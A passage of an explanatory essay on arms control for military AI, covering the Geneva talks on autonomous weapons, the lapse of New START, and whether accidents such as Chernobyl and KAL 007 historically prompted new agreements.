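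Governments went slightly further at the next review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years but left open whether it will be legally binding. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting treaty negotiations, but their effort failed, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

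China says it supports a ban, but only on weapons that combine several extreme traits, such as being impossible to stop once launched and learning to exceed human expectations. A V2U without a modem cannot be stopped once launched, but as far as anyone knows it does not learn in that way, so the ban would not cover it.

Supporters of a treaty are numerous enough to leave the Geneva talks and write one without the opponents, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. In a UN committee in October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations, according to a count by the International Committee of the Red Cross reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such a treaty could make autonomous weapons disreputable, but it would not bind the states that build most of them. Members might also leave if they felt threatened, as Finland, Poland and the three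 Baltic states decided to do with the landmine ban in 2025 because of Russia.

Even a strong treaty from Geneva would cover only part of the danger. The strike on the school in Minab and the false report on the Chinese ship both involved software that advised people, so neither would have broken a ban on autonomous weapons.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year and that Trump ignored the offer. By September the Kremlin was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says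 US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

The treaty's end does not by itself make an AI accident more likely. The 1971 agreement has no expiry date, and when Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep announcing its long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. But the two sides now know less about each other's forces, so an odd movement or a false alarm is harder to dismiss. The two countries made one small gain on the day the treaty expired, agreeing to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021.

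Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen on 19 November that nobody can win a nuclear war, and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the text would not compel anyone, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. A three-way agreement to report malfunctions in nuclear warning systems would be one such mechanism and would require little of the three countries, but no government is known to have proposed such an agreement.

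### Does disaster bring restraint?

Hinton's hope that a disaster would make leaders pay attention has some historical support. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a hotline the following June.

States responded to Chernobyl even faster, adopting two conventions in Vienna on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to promptly notify others of a nuclear accident that could send harmful radiation across a border, and the other has countries arrange to help one another after an accident. The Soviet Union, which had kept silent in April, signed both on the first day.

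The duty to notify under these conventions covers accidents at reactors and other listed facilities. The states with nuclear weapons kept accidents involving those weapons out of it and promised only to report them voluntarily. Russia felt little obligation to share information after the explosion at Nyonoksa in August 2019. In the days that followed, several Russian stations that measure radioactive particles for the test-ban treaty's monitoring network stopped sending data.

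People who speak of an AI Chernobyl are often thinking of the later decline of nuclear power. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) links Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide, and states that countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before.

The article attributes the first figure only to "statistical analysis". This is a guess, but the source may be Fuhrmann (2012), *Splitting Atoms*, which tested how accidents and other factors affected reactor building in 129 countries between 1965 and 2000. Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, studied 31 countries over a longer period and, unlike Fuhrmann, found that Three Mile Island did not reduce construction starts worldwide, although Chernobyl did. The claim about Chernobyl is therefore fairly safe,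 but the 72% figure remains in doubt.

The second figure is also easy to misunderstand, because it concerns new reactors rather than existing ones. A country whose chance of starting a reactor fell from 10% a year to 1% would be 90% less likely to build, even if all its existing reactors kept running. The number of operating reactors worldwide rose only slightly, from 420 in 1989 to 443 in 2019, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. Other causes contributed to the slowdown. Construction starts had peaked in the mid-1970s, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly in the countries best able to build reactors.

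Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) summarises research by Makarin, Qian and Wang, who found that coal and other fossil-fuel interests in the United States and Britain also used Chernobyl to lobby against new reactors. Reactor construction fell mainly in democracies, where voters and lobbyists could influence the decision. This restraint also did harm, because air pollution from the coal plants that ran in place of reactors shortened lives.

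Disasters also differ in their effects. After the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima, Fuhrmann (2011) cautioned in *Nuclear Inertia* against assuming that a worldwide retreat from nuclear power would follow, as it had after Chernobyl. Germany did give up nuclear power, but China kept building reactors.

Chernobyl's effect on nuclear *weapons* is the closer parallel for military AI, but it is much harder to find. The world's stock of warheads peaked in 1986 and then fell for decades. However, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons in January 1986, three months before the explosion. He later said the accident had changed his view of nuclear war, but it at most strengthened a policy he already had.

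The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a more encouraging case because it was reached without a disaster. A long series of collisions and near misses was enough, partly because admirals on both sides worried about their own ships. Armed forces that record small failures of autonomous systems and discuss them with a rival might reach an agreement the same way.

### Hidden, blamed on the enemy or put to use

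The Soviet government could not hide Chernobyl because the wind carried radioactive fallout to Sweden. An AI targeting error would be easier to hide, because it leaves a crater like any other and only the army that fired has the logs.

An honest government would also have a military reason to hide the cause of an accident. If it announces that its drones mistake civilian lorries for launchers in dust haze, the enemy can hide its launchers among lorries and wait for haze. The Soviet Union's admission that its reactors had bad control rods gave its enemies no such advantage in battle. A workable agreement would therefore let a state keep the technical cause secret, but ask it to say that the weapon was its own, that nobody ordered the attack and that it has withdrawn that type of weapon.

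Commanders could easily blame the enemy for an accident, because the enemy often does interfere. If a drone kills a bus full of people, its commander can say that jamming sent it off course. That may be true, and outsiders could rarely disprove it.

Several of these reactions followed when the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on 1 September 1983, killing 269 people. Moscow first denied responsibility and then called the flight a spy mission. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but Moscow did not admit to having them until 1992. President Ronald Reagan cited the attack when he pressed Congress to fund new weapons, including the MX nuclear missile. But governments also agreed in May 1984 to amend the main treaty on civil aviation to explicitly ban using weapons against airliners in flight. The amendment did not take effect until 1998, and the Vincennes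 shot down Iran Air 655 in the meantime.

An AI accident could likewise lead to faster deployment. If one country's autonomous boats sank another's frigate by mistake, the second country's admirals might conclude that crewed ships can't survive near such boats and that their navy needs its own. The first country's navy might say, perhaps correctly, that a newer model would not have made the error. The full version of the CNAS article, in Just Security, warns that a slowdown after an incident could let China overtake the United States. It concludes that Washington should prevent the incident, but a government that had failed to do so could use the same reasoning to refuse to slow down. After the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

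Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that deadly AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Such mistakes probably will recur, but a catastrophe will force everyone to reconsider only if everyone learns what caused it and the states involved fear a repeat more than they fear falling behind. Both conditions held after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the leaders on both sides. They are less likely to hold after a strike on a remote village, but may well hold after an exchange of fire between American and Chinese ships that neither government wanted to continue.

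What diplomats could agree on at such a moment would depend partly on what they had already written. In 1984 and 1985, the IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance and on reporting accidents across borders. Governments treated them as optional, but after Chernobyl negotiators turned them into two conventions within months. A detailed draft of an autonomous incidents agreement would give diplomats a similar start, even if no navy would sign it today.
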